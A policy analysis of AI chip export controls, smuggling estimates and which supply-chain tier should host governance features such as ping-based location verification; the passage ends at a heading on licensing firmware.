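# Which Tier of the AI Chip Supply Chain Should Carry Hardware Governance Features

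## How an AI accelerator reaches its user, and what it means for a tier to carry a feature

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the many parallel calculations that AI requires. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), such as the H100. Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a licence before sending the most powerful accelerators to China, but smugglers have sent large numbers there without one. Governments and researchers have proposed hardware governance features as a partial answer. These are functions in the chip, or in the board or server around it, that would show where the chip is, make its use depend on a valid licence, or reveal that someone has opened or altered it. Members of the US Congress are negotiating the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported accelerators to have some mechanism for detecting diversion,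 the movement of a controlled product to a place or user its export terms do not allow.

Many companies handle an AI accelerator before anyone computes with it. Each stage of this supply chain, together with the firms that work at it, is a tier. Some of these firms would have to build the hardware governance features, maintain them and take the blame when they fail. Which tier suits which task depends largely on who owns the part at that stage, who keeps records of it and how many firms do the same work.

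### From design to rented machine

An accelerator begins with a designer. Nvidia lays out the circuits and writes the low-level software that runs on them, but like AMD, it has no chip factory. Google designs accelerators called TPUs with Broadcom. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of computing power, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia is the largest designer, and nearly all the public evidence of smuggling concerns its chips, but a rule that applied only to Nvidia would miss a lot of computing power.

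The design goes to a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. For advanced accelerators this is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, put TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90 percent as of 2023. TSMC prints dozens of copies of the design on each wafer of silicon. A packaging house then cuts up the wafer, mounts the good pieces beside stacks of fast memory, and tests the finished part. TSMC also does much of the packaging, alongside specialists such as ASE and Amkor. The foundry and the packager hold the chips while they work on them, but they work to the designer's order, and the designer owns the finished chips.

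Next, a board maker mounts the chip on a module or card with its power supply and connectors. Some board makers are contractors who assemble modules that Nvidia owns until it sells them. Others buy the chips and sell cards under their own brands.

A server integrator buys the modules and builds them into complete servers. Gao and Hawkins (2025), in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, name Dell, Supermicro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise among the companies that do this for Nvidia's chips. These firms own the servers they build and sell them to data-centre operators, directly or through intermediaries. An intermediary may own the servers for only a week and never unpack them.

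The server finally goes to the company that will run it, often a cloud provider that rents it out. These providers include giants such as Amazon and Microsoft and newer specialists known as neoclouds. Their customers have remote access, meaning they use an accelerator over a network without ever having it in their possession. Some cloud companies lease accelerators in bulk from other cloud companies and rent them out again, which puts one more firm between the chip and its user.

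Many chips skip some of these steps. In its fiscal 2026 filing, Nvidia classifies everyone who buys from it as a direct customer, including board makers, distributors, server makers, cloud providers and AI developers. Indirect customers buy through those firms. Cloud providers and AI developers are in both groups, so the same company can buy one batch of chips directly from Nvidia and the next through a chain of other firms.

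Nobody publishes a register of the firms at each tier, so the counts below are orders of magnitude.

| Tier | What its records show | Firms that matter |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Identity and test results of each chip; the first buyer | About ten outside China, Nvidia the largest |
| Foundry | Wafer and production lot; the designer who placed the order | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind |
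| Packaging house | Which silicon and memory went into which package | Fewer than ten |
| Board maker | Which chip is on which board | One or two dozen |
| Server integrator | Which boards are in which server; the server's buyer; repairs | A few dozen |
| Distributor or reseller | Invoices, shipping papers, customs declarations | Unknown, probably hundreds |
| Cloud provider | Where each server stands; the account that rents it | A handful of giants, a hundred or more neoclouds |

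Firms at one end of the supply chain record the chip's identity, and firms at the other end record the user's name. No single firm's records connect the two, except where one company does nearly everything, as Google does when it runs its own TPUs.

### What the export controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, writes the rules, decides licence applications and investigates breaches. BIS first controlled advanced accelerators in a rule of 7 October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened that rule a year later. The controls cover chips above certain performance levels and computers that contain them, so a finished server needs a licence just as a loose chip does. They still apply after the first export, so a resale from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within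 a single country, can also need a licence. They also cover chips made abroad with American technology, and would have little effect if they didn't, because the foundries are mostly outside the US.

Since November 2023, licensing has depended on where the buyer and its parent are headquartered as well as on the destination. An exporter needs a licence to supply a company anywhere outside the United States if that company, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this on 31 May 2026. The rule at first applied only to exporters who knew where the buyer's headquarters were. Hogan Lovells's *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) explains that it now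 applies on strict liability, so an exporter who sincerely believed the buyer was Singaporean has still broken the rule if the parent turns out to be Chinese. The rule does not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States, which McGuire (2026) calls a loophole in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its export controls. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had developed for China to comply with earlier limits, and in July it lifted the restriction. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews applications to sell certain semiconductors to China. Its conditions cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to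 American users, and require the buyer to screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. The AI Diffusion Rule, from the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences worldwide, but BIS never enforced it.

The newest change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American-headquartered company. They also need one for any data centre, wherever it is, that they know will rent a significant volume of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. Such rentals had generally been legal until then. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)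 gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, the regulators' measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. If a data centre crosses it after the chips have arrived, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the licence. This is the first time a firm at the end of the chain can need a licence because of how it uses chips it already has.

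BIS detects violations using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures, and visits to overseas buyers. Its budget is small. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in June 2025, compares BIS's annual budget of $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcement, with the $140 million in profit that smugglers had probably made from just three reported schemes. The White House has since requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, doubts that even this would close the gap and concludes that private firms will have to do much of the verification.

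### Why the designer often does not know the user

Two direct customers accounted for 22 and 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). But direct customers often resell the chips, so Nvidia may not know where they end up. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes chips passing through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the user, with a chance to smuggle at each sale. In the typical case he described in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), a server company sells to a buyer it believes is legitimate, but the buyer is really in China and the server ends up in Hong Kong or Shenzhen.

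Nvidia's sales figures are a poor guide to where its chips are installed. A senior Singaporean official said in early 2025 that chips physically shipped to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, though Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers there, as Gao and Hawkins reported. That gap is not in itself evidence of smuggling, since a company can pay for chips in one country and install them in another. During fiscal 2026 Nvidia began reporting revenue by the location of its direct customers' headquarters, which may also be far from the chips.

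Nvidia does know something about where its chips end up. It has inspected some large installations in person, and The Information reported in 2024 that Nvidia had asked Dell and Supermicro to check that customers in Southeast Asia still had their servers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold to. McGuire thinks Nvidia may have ignored warning signs about at least one buyer, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. If that is right, blacklisting Megaspeed did not cut off its supply, because other companies could still sell to it.

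### How many chips go astray

The figure now in circulation, over 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, comes from CSET's interview, where Tavenner attributes it to "one estimate" without naming it. Two published estimates fit, but they use different units. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a central estimate of 466,000 physical chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that converts every chip into the number of H100s with the same computing speed, but only 378,000 physical chips. The gap between the two units grows as smugglers move to newer chips that are each as fast as several H100s. Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents is about 660,000, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

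CNAS did the pioneering work on estimating how many controlled chips are smuggled into China. In October 2023 it guessed that hundreds, perhaps low thousands, would arrive that year (CNAS 2023). By June 2025 its median estimate for 2024 alone was 140,000, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The technique is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and works out the total. The spread of totals is the estimate. CNAS simulated two routes. In one, smugglers use shell companies to buy modest quantities from resellers in third countries. In the other, they set up genuine cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and send part of the stock on to China. As a cross-check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about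 100,000 H100s. It called that data patchy and likely unreliable.

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. On the export side, it collected the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected schemes, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass those sellers. That gave about 700,000. Epoch AI then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the export side, and reported a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

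Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that is detected, which nobody has measured. If investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent. Epoch AI's middle guess is 25 percent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argues that detection should be easier than for some other illicit trades, because one arrest tends to expose a smuggler's earlier shipments. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on analogy, and halving the assumed detection rate almost doubles the estimated total.

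I would expect the real uncertainty to be wider still than the published range.

Averaging two estimates automatically narrows the spread, and the two sides share some of the same cases. The three published estimates are not fully independent either, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 2024 figure and Epoch AI took much of its model of the Chinese market from CNAS. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than it looks. Customs data offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. That gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on one route.

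Two alleged schemes, one involving Supermicro employees and the other Megaspeed, make up about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of documented cases, and no court has yet ruled on most of the allegations in the list. Reporters in China found dozens of small dealers, many with only a few dozen chips to sell. A feature that catches a fake cloud company with thousands of servers may do little about these dealers, and nobody knows how the total divides between large schemes and small dealers.

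### Five jobs in one word

People who say that chip makers or cloud companies should "carry" a governance feature may mean that these companies should do any of five jobs. One example of such a feature is ping-based location verification, which times a chip's replies to trusted servers to work out the maximum distance between the chip and those servers.

Different tiers would build different features. The designer would build in location pings, since it controls the chip's circuits and low-level software, while the integrator would put a seal on a server's case. Some features don't need to be built. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would count periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism".

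Someone has to install the keys and settings. A chip's reply to a ping proves little unless the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip has, so keys must be installed one chip at a time. This could happen at the packaging house's test bench or later, on the board or in the server. Settings such as the country where the chip may operate can only be installed once the buyer is known.

For the feature to work from day to day, the chip needs power and a network connection, which the data-centre operator controls. The trusted servers must also be up, and someone else probably runs those. Avellar notes that timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone has switched them on.

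Then someone must read the results and decide what a missing or odd reply means. Avellar lists BIS, the exporting company, and an independent auditor accredited by BIS as candidates, though no accreditation scheme exists yet. She also distinguishes between checking a chip's location and checking who has it and what they use it for. Firms at different tiers hold these two kinds of information.

The last job is taking legal responsibility for the feature, which means holding the licence, reporting any suspected diversion and paying any fine. Under present rules, this falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chip, and since November 2026 it can also fall on a data centre's owner or operator. A designer that is not also the exporter may have no such duty for a particular sale.

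The jobs involved in a governance feature are easy to divide among different parties. Under CNAS's 2025 proposal, designers would write the location software, owners abroad would use it to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, and BIS would require that proof before they could import more. Dividing the work can also create conflicts of interest. An exporter that both sells the chips and checks the reports has some reason to look for an innocent explanation when a chip goes missing, because the loss reflects badly on its own customer.

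### What to ask of each tier

Five questions bear on which tier should hold which job.

A rule for designers needs about ten companies to comply, while a rule for server integrators needs dozens, and smugglers will buy from the least careful integrators. A government can reduce the number of firms in a crowded tier by licensing it. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certifying distributors and requiring exporters to use approved logistics firms, which would give the government a list of middlemen, whose number is now unknown.

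A governance feature may not stay with an accelerator after resale, because owners can take servers apart and sell the modules separately. A function inside the chip moves with the chip, but a seal on the server's case stays with the case, and a paper certificate reaches the next owner only if the seller passes it on.

Firms differ in how much they gain from diversion. Every company upstream earns revenue on a chip that is later diverted, whether or not it suspects anything, but resellers who knowingly divert chips earn much more. Epoch AI puts grey-market prices at perhaps one and a half to two times the original price. A tier where firms can earn that markup is a risky place for a feature that someone could switch off.

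Firms in the supply chain differ in how much they can do after a chip is sold. A designer can issue new software and refuse support to a suspect buyer. A foundry has no contact with the chip after delivering it. The operator can do almost anything to the machine, which helps governance if the operator is honest.

Of the firms in the supply chain, the cloud provider knows the user best, because it opens the customer's account and sends the bill. But on one of the two smuggling routes that CNAS modelled, the cloud provider is the smuggler's front company.

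## Location verification

Location verification is any method of checking where a chip is after its sale. Regulators want it because a sales record gives only a buyer and an address, and a server can leave that address the day after it arrives. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in October 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, compares the available methods. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a working method would give BIS a lead whenever a chip turned up outside its intended location, and would make smugglers spend money to evade the check. He thinks nobody can know how much smuggling that extra cost would deter.

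### The methods CSET compared

CSET sorted location verification methods into five kinds. In a physical inspection, someone goes to the data centre and checks the chips there against a list. In a mail-in inspection, the owner sends chips to the inspector. In a video inspection, the owner takes a camera through the server hall while the inspector directs it. Inventory management tools are programs a data centre uses to keep track of its own equipment. Geolocation mechanisms work out a chip's position from satellite signals, the networks around it, or the time messages take to reach it and come back.

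The team asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, someone other than the owner must be able to check the result, the result must be right, and cheating must be hard for the owner. The inspector must also be able to repeat the check, since a chip that is in Singapore in March may be elsewhere by June.

Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Security was the common problem because the owner supplies the evidence in mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory programs. Mailing in a chip shows that the owner can get hold of it, but not where it normally runs. Avellar warns that a dishonest owner could show a remote inspector AI-generated video. An inventory program depends on the honesty of the company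 that runs it. Owners can also stage a physical inspection, but they have to fill a room with hardware, or something that looks like it, on the day the inspector comes.

CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. This would allow for a better method later, but exporters would have two choices for now.

### Why satellites and network addresses fall short

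*Tracking AI Chips* and the earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, both reject satellite positioning as a way to verify a chip's location. A GPS receiver works out its own position, usually to within 3 to 100 metres, and then has to report it. Data centres are full of metal and radio interference, so a receiver inside a server may not pick up the satellites at all. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin showed this in 2013, when they steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments registering anything wrong. Armed forces use encrypted satellite signals that are harder to imitate, but do not share them with civilian users. Receivers that can detect imitation usually need several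 antennas or other extra parts, and an advanced AI chip has little room for them.

Topology-based methods estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Phone companies locate handsets this way, using the masts within range, and can often place one to within 50 to 500 metres in a city. An AI accelerator has no antenna, so the nearest equivalent is its internet address, which shows where its traffic seems to join the internet. A virtual private network can easily change this apparent location.

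Whether these weaknesses matter depends on the owner. IAPS uses a scale of three adversaries that Aarne, Fist and Withers devised for other security features in chips. A minimally adversarial owner, such as a large American technology company, has much to lose and little to gain from cheating, so even GPS would probably be enough. A covertly adversarial owner, such as a shell company buying chips for someone else, will spend real money on cheating but wants to avoid being caught. An openly adversarial owner, such as a hostile state, spends freely and doesn't mind being caught. Export enforcement mostly deals with covert adversaries, and IAPS concluded that only ping-based methods had much chance against them.

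### How a ping limits the distance

Ping-based verification measures how quickly a chip responds to a message, rather than relying on the chip to report its location. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the sender.

1. Before the chip ships, its maker stores a secret key inside it that no other chip has, and records a matching public key.
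2. Once the chip is running, a trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends it a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
4. The landmark server stops the clock and uses the public key to check the signature. A valid signature means that the reply came from that chip, and the random number means that nobody recorded the reply in advance.
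5. The landmark server turns the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and a message has to travel from the server to the chip and back. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most 100 × *t* km from the server. Any time the chip spends on signing counts towards *t*, so it can only make the chip look further away than it is.

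Suppose a company in Singapore has bought a batch of accelerators and BIS wants to confirm that they haven't been moved to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Even over a straight cable, a message from a landmark server in Singapore would take 13 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and the same to return. Any valid reply from a chip in under 26 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen, and a reply in 5 milliseconds places the chip within 500 km of the server.

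The southern tip of Hainan is closer to Singapore than Shenzhen is, at only about 2,000 km, so a limit meant to exclude all of China should be nearer 20 milliseconds. Radio and laser links carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a smuggler using one could beat a limit based on fibre. A regulator who worries about that can base the limit on the vacuum speed of light, which no signal can exceed. The table gives both limits for several pairs of places. IAPS uses the last two pairs as examples of how close a permitted city can be to a restricted country.

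| Landmark server | Restricted place | Distance | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Singapore | Southern Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

A landmark server in Singapore can confirm that chips 300 km away in Kuala Lumpur are in a permitted location, with a wide timing margin. Near Kaliningrad, the margin is so small that the server would have to be almost next to the chip.

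### Why a slow reply proves nothing

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to its own website, hosted in New York. The message passed through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covered 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. Congestion adds further delay. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away.

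IAPS used measured internet delays to test the method on a hypothetical case in which a Japanese company buys a controlled chip and the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, a signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka. That circle includes Japan and South Korea but not China. It also touches North Korea, but IAPS thinks a reply that quick from there is extremely unlikely. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, a signal takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, and the circle grows to 4,848 km. Shanghai is less than 1,400 km from Osaka, so the signal took more than three times as long as a straight fibre would have needed. The measurement therefore leaves Shanghai as a possible location but doesn't show that the chip is there.

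*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives the chip's maximum distance from the server as *r* = ½*ρκc*, where *ρ* is the round-trip time, *c* is the speed of light and *κ* is the assumed signal speed as a fraction of *c*. A dishonest owner can lengthen *ρ* by delaying the reply, but can't make it shorter than the journey requires. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near the server, while a slow reply may be due to a distant chip, a poor connection or a deliberate delay.

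Delay can only make a chip look further away, so the landmark server can send a hundred pings and keep the fastest reply. This prevents random congestion from making an honest owner's chip look too far away, though it won't help a data centre whose traffic always takes a long detour.

The burden of proof should fall on the chip's owner, because a smuggler could otherwise evade the check by delaying the reply. IAPS suggests that regulators treat a chip as possibly in a restricted place when its reply takes longer than a set time, so that a smuggler gains nothing by adding delay. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* defends the method on similar grounds, arguing that added delay widens the area where the chip might be, which itself looks suspicious.

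A strict limit on ping times will sometimes fail chips that are where their owners say they are. When IAPS tested real ping times against a limit that assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, it found that such failures would be common, perhaps more than half of all cases. A looser limit based on typical internet delays would pass more of these chips, but a well-funded adversary with an unusually direct private line could then make a chip appear closer than it is. Putting landmark servers closer to the chips is a better remedy, because correctly located chips could then easily meet even the strict limit.

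Checking that a chip is outside China is much easier than locating it, because a single fast reply to one honest server is enough to show this. To locate a chip, a regulator would need several landmark servers and would look for the area where the circles around them overlap. With good coverage, the best published methods have a median error below 10 km. However, an adversary may be able to shift the apparent position by delaying replies to only some servers, and could also shift it by taking over the landmark servers. IAPS cites an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which control of a third of the servers shifted the result by about 700 km.

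### Where the servers go and what they cost

IAPS estimated that at most a few dozen landmark servers would cover the world for anti-smuggling purposes. The Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would need only several each because they are far from restricted countries. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of South-East Asia would need one for each big city or small region. Servers inside China would locate chips there more precisely, but IAPS considers putting them there a security risk because Chinese agencies could access them.

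Ordinary servers are good enough for location verification. In 2024, IAPS estimated that each would cost $1,500 to $3,000, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year for space and maintenance, and that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A newer report by Avellar, also published by IAPS, puts the firmware (the low-level software on the chip) at under $1 million, but the server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the low end of that range is more than seven times the $325,000 a year that space and maintenance for fifty servers would cost at the top of IAPS's 2024 range. IAPS called its own figures extremely tentative, so Avellar's are safer for planning. Even at $12.5 million a year, a scheme covering 500,000 exported chips would cost only $25 a year per chip, and the chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each.

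### Tests on existing chips

Nvidia's chips already have most of what the method needs. The H100 can perform attestation, using a key stored inside it to sign a statement of its identity and state. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for a rival system, notes that Nvidia's attestation service checks the chip's firmware and security mode but not its location. According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia could add the necessary timing with a firmware update, because the chip already has the communication hardware.

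Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which reports a successful demonstration on H100s. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tested a different approach on rented Nvidia GPUs, without a key from Nvidia. It recognised each chip by a fingerprint, a pattern of measurements peculiar to that chip, and used timing to locate it. Timing narrowed the location to 79 km for a B200, a recent chip in a region with many landmark servers, and to 298 km for an older V100, whose nearest honest landmark was further away.

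The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, puts the precision of ping-based verification at about 50 miles (80 km) in *The Chip Security Act*. The B200 result agrees almost exactly, but the V100 result is nearly four times worse, most likely because of how the servers are distributed rather than the age of the chip. A government that wanted 80 km precision would have to pay for enough servers in each region.

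Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software also infers location from reply times, as The Decoder reported in December 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says that the software now covers more than 100,000 GPUs. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, nonetheless described the location-tracking mandates in the Chip Security Act as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him in private that the company could meet the mandates. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Foster has an obvious interest in the story, but the demonstrations make his version easier to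 believe. They show that timing works when the owner cooperates, but are much weaker evidence that it works when the owner is trying to defeat it.

### What the cost simulation found

CSET compared the cost-effectiveness of the two methods that qualified, physical inspections and ping-based verification, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. For each scenario, it modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

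Running millions of scenarios is a way to handle inputs nobody has measured, such as how many chips smugglers divert. A result that holds in every scenario doesn't depend on guessing any one input correctly, but it still requires that the real situation fall within the ranges tested and that the model treat both methods fairly. If most smugglers found a cheap way to defeat the pings and no scenario allowed for that, the comparison would make the pings look more effective than they are.

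The result is plausible given how the costs scale. Most of the cost of a ping scheme is the firmware and the server network, which cost about the same for ten thousand chips as for a million. Inspection costs rise with the number of sites because inspectors have to travel, but they can check a sample of the chips at each site. If a company bought 10,000 chips and secretly sold a tenth of them, and an inspector asked to see 50 chips chosen at random by serial number, the chance that all 50 would be present is 0.9^50, or about half a percent. Inspecting a large data centre can therefore be good value. Visiting a company that bought only 40 chips costs nearly as much and can recover at most 40. Smugglers who buy through many small shell companies make inspections expensive, but each extra buyer adds almost nothing to the cost of the pings.

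The scheme with the best value per dollar may not find the most chips. Finding 100 chips for $1 million is better value than finding 5,000 for $100 million, yet a government might reasonably pay for both. The summary on CSET's *export controls* page recommends a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections, which Feldgoise thinks would be especially useful for following up leads. Avellar similarly suggests using pings first, then a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. That arrangement makes sense because a suspicious ping doesn't identify who took the chip, and random inspections usually go to companies that have done nothing wrong.

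### Silent chips and the list of where chips should be

A chip must be powered and connected to answer a ping, so pings cannot verify the location of chips in crates or in data centres kept offline for security. For those data centres, the CAIS Action Fund points to periodic on-site audits, which the Chip Security Act would permit. An owner can also refuse to take part by cutting the power or blocking the connection, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* acknowledges.

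A smuggled chip will therefore probably respond to a location check too slowly or not at all, rather than report that it is in Shanghai. The regulator can learn something from a missing response only if someone has kept a list of the chips that should respond. IAPS proposes a registry that records each chip's identifier, the company that bought it and its expected location. Mobile phone networks already do something similar. Every handset has a unique number, and networks can refuse a phone whose number is on a register of stolen ones.

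A registry would produce many false alarms if regulators looked at chips one by one. Suppose it lists 500,000 chips, and 2 percent do not respond on any given day because they are broken, under repair or in storage. BIS would face 10,000 unresponsive chips every day and could not investigate them all. But if one small company bought 300 chips last month and none respond, the pattern would stand out. IAPS therefore expects regulators to watch groups of chips that share a buyer or a shipping company. They could also watch for a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time, which may mean that someone has moved it, although a change in internet routing can look the same.

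The registry would also make cheating harder for an owner who keeps chips connected. If it records only that a chip is outside China, a smuggler can claim the chip is anywhere else in the world. If it records a city with a landmark server, the chip has to respond as fast as a chip in that city would. Keeping the registry up to date would require the designer to supply chip identities, and server integrators, resellers or operators to report where the chips went. Each lawful resale would need a new entry, or the chip would soon appear stolen.

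A chip may already be in China by the time it misses a location check. More frequent checks would shorten the delay but would not bring the chip back. Checks help by deterring or blocking later shipments. AI Frontiers describes an imperfect check as an early signal that would let BIS act sooner and raise the risk for smugglers, and under the CNAS proposal, buyers who could not show where their chips were would get no more. *5G CATS* describes the gap between detection and enforcement as the main weakness of today's systems, which report a chip's location but leave enforcement to an exporter, regulator or inspector. It proposes an extra hardware component that would use the 5G mobile network to put an upper bound on the chip's distance and could act against a chip in the wrong place. This would require new hardware, while pings need only new software on chips that data centres already own.

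### If the key gets out

The signature in a ping is useful only while the chip's key is secret. Anyone who copied the key could have a different computer near the landmark server answer in the chip's place. The replies would be fast and the signatures valid, wherever the real chip was. Smugglers have physical access to the chips they move, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that adversaries with such access might be able to extract a chip's key.

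The damage from a leaked key depends on where the leak happens. If every chip has its own key, a thief who opens one chip can impersonate only that chip, and may destroy expensive hardware in the process. A leak from the company that installs the keys could compromise thousands of chips at once. The landmark servers pose less of this risk because they need only the public keys, which a thief could not use to forge a reply.

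Tee and Happel propose replacing the stored key with a fingerprint of each GPU, based on small physical differences that arise in manufacturing and that a thief can't copy like a file. Their prototype recognised GPUs it had measured before with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A working scheme would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips as they heat up and age, and even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. It would also have to link the fingerprint to the timed reply so that the regulator could be sure both came from the same machine. For now, a well-protected key is the more practical choice, with fingerprints as a possible second check.

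### Who is using the chip

A chip can stay where its licence says and still serve a customer the rules are meant to exclude. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Its pings would look identical in either case. The article is right that location doesn't reveal who is using a chip, but evidence from existing chips contradicts its conclusion that tracking at scale isn't feasible.

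Location verification does not show who owns or uses a chip. This matters more now that licence requirements can depend on where a buyer is headquartered or who a data centre's tenants are. An operator can break either rule without moving a chip. A ping also would not show that a data centre had sold its servers to a neighbouring company.

Supporters of location pings see the limited data they reveal as an advantage. The Heritage Foundation notes that pings can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data, and the CAIS Action Fund stresses that they show nothing about the work the chip is doing. That is a fair answer to a cloud company worried about its customers' secrets, but it also means that somebody must check the users separately. Avellar proposes that exporters search corporate filings and other public records for hidden links between a buyer and restricted companies. They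 can do that before a sale, but she warns that it can't serve as continuous monitoring afterwards, when the buyer may have new owners or customers.

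## Licensing firmware

A location check can only show that a chip has gone missing, whereas offline licensing would stop the chip from working. Under such a scheme, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid licence, a small digital file signed by an issuer that permits a limited amount of use. Licensing firmware checks the licence, and if the allowance runs out before a new file is supplied, the chip slows drastically or stops. The scheme is "offline" because the file can reach the chip by any route, even by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection. This licence is separate from the export licence that BIS grants to a seller, though a government could make one depend on the other.

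### How it differs from other limits on a chip

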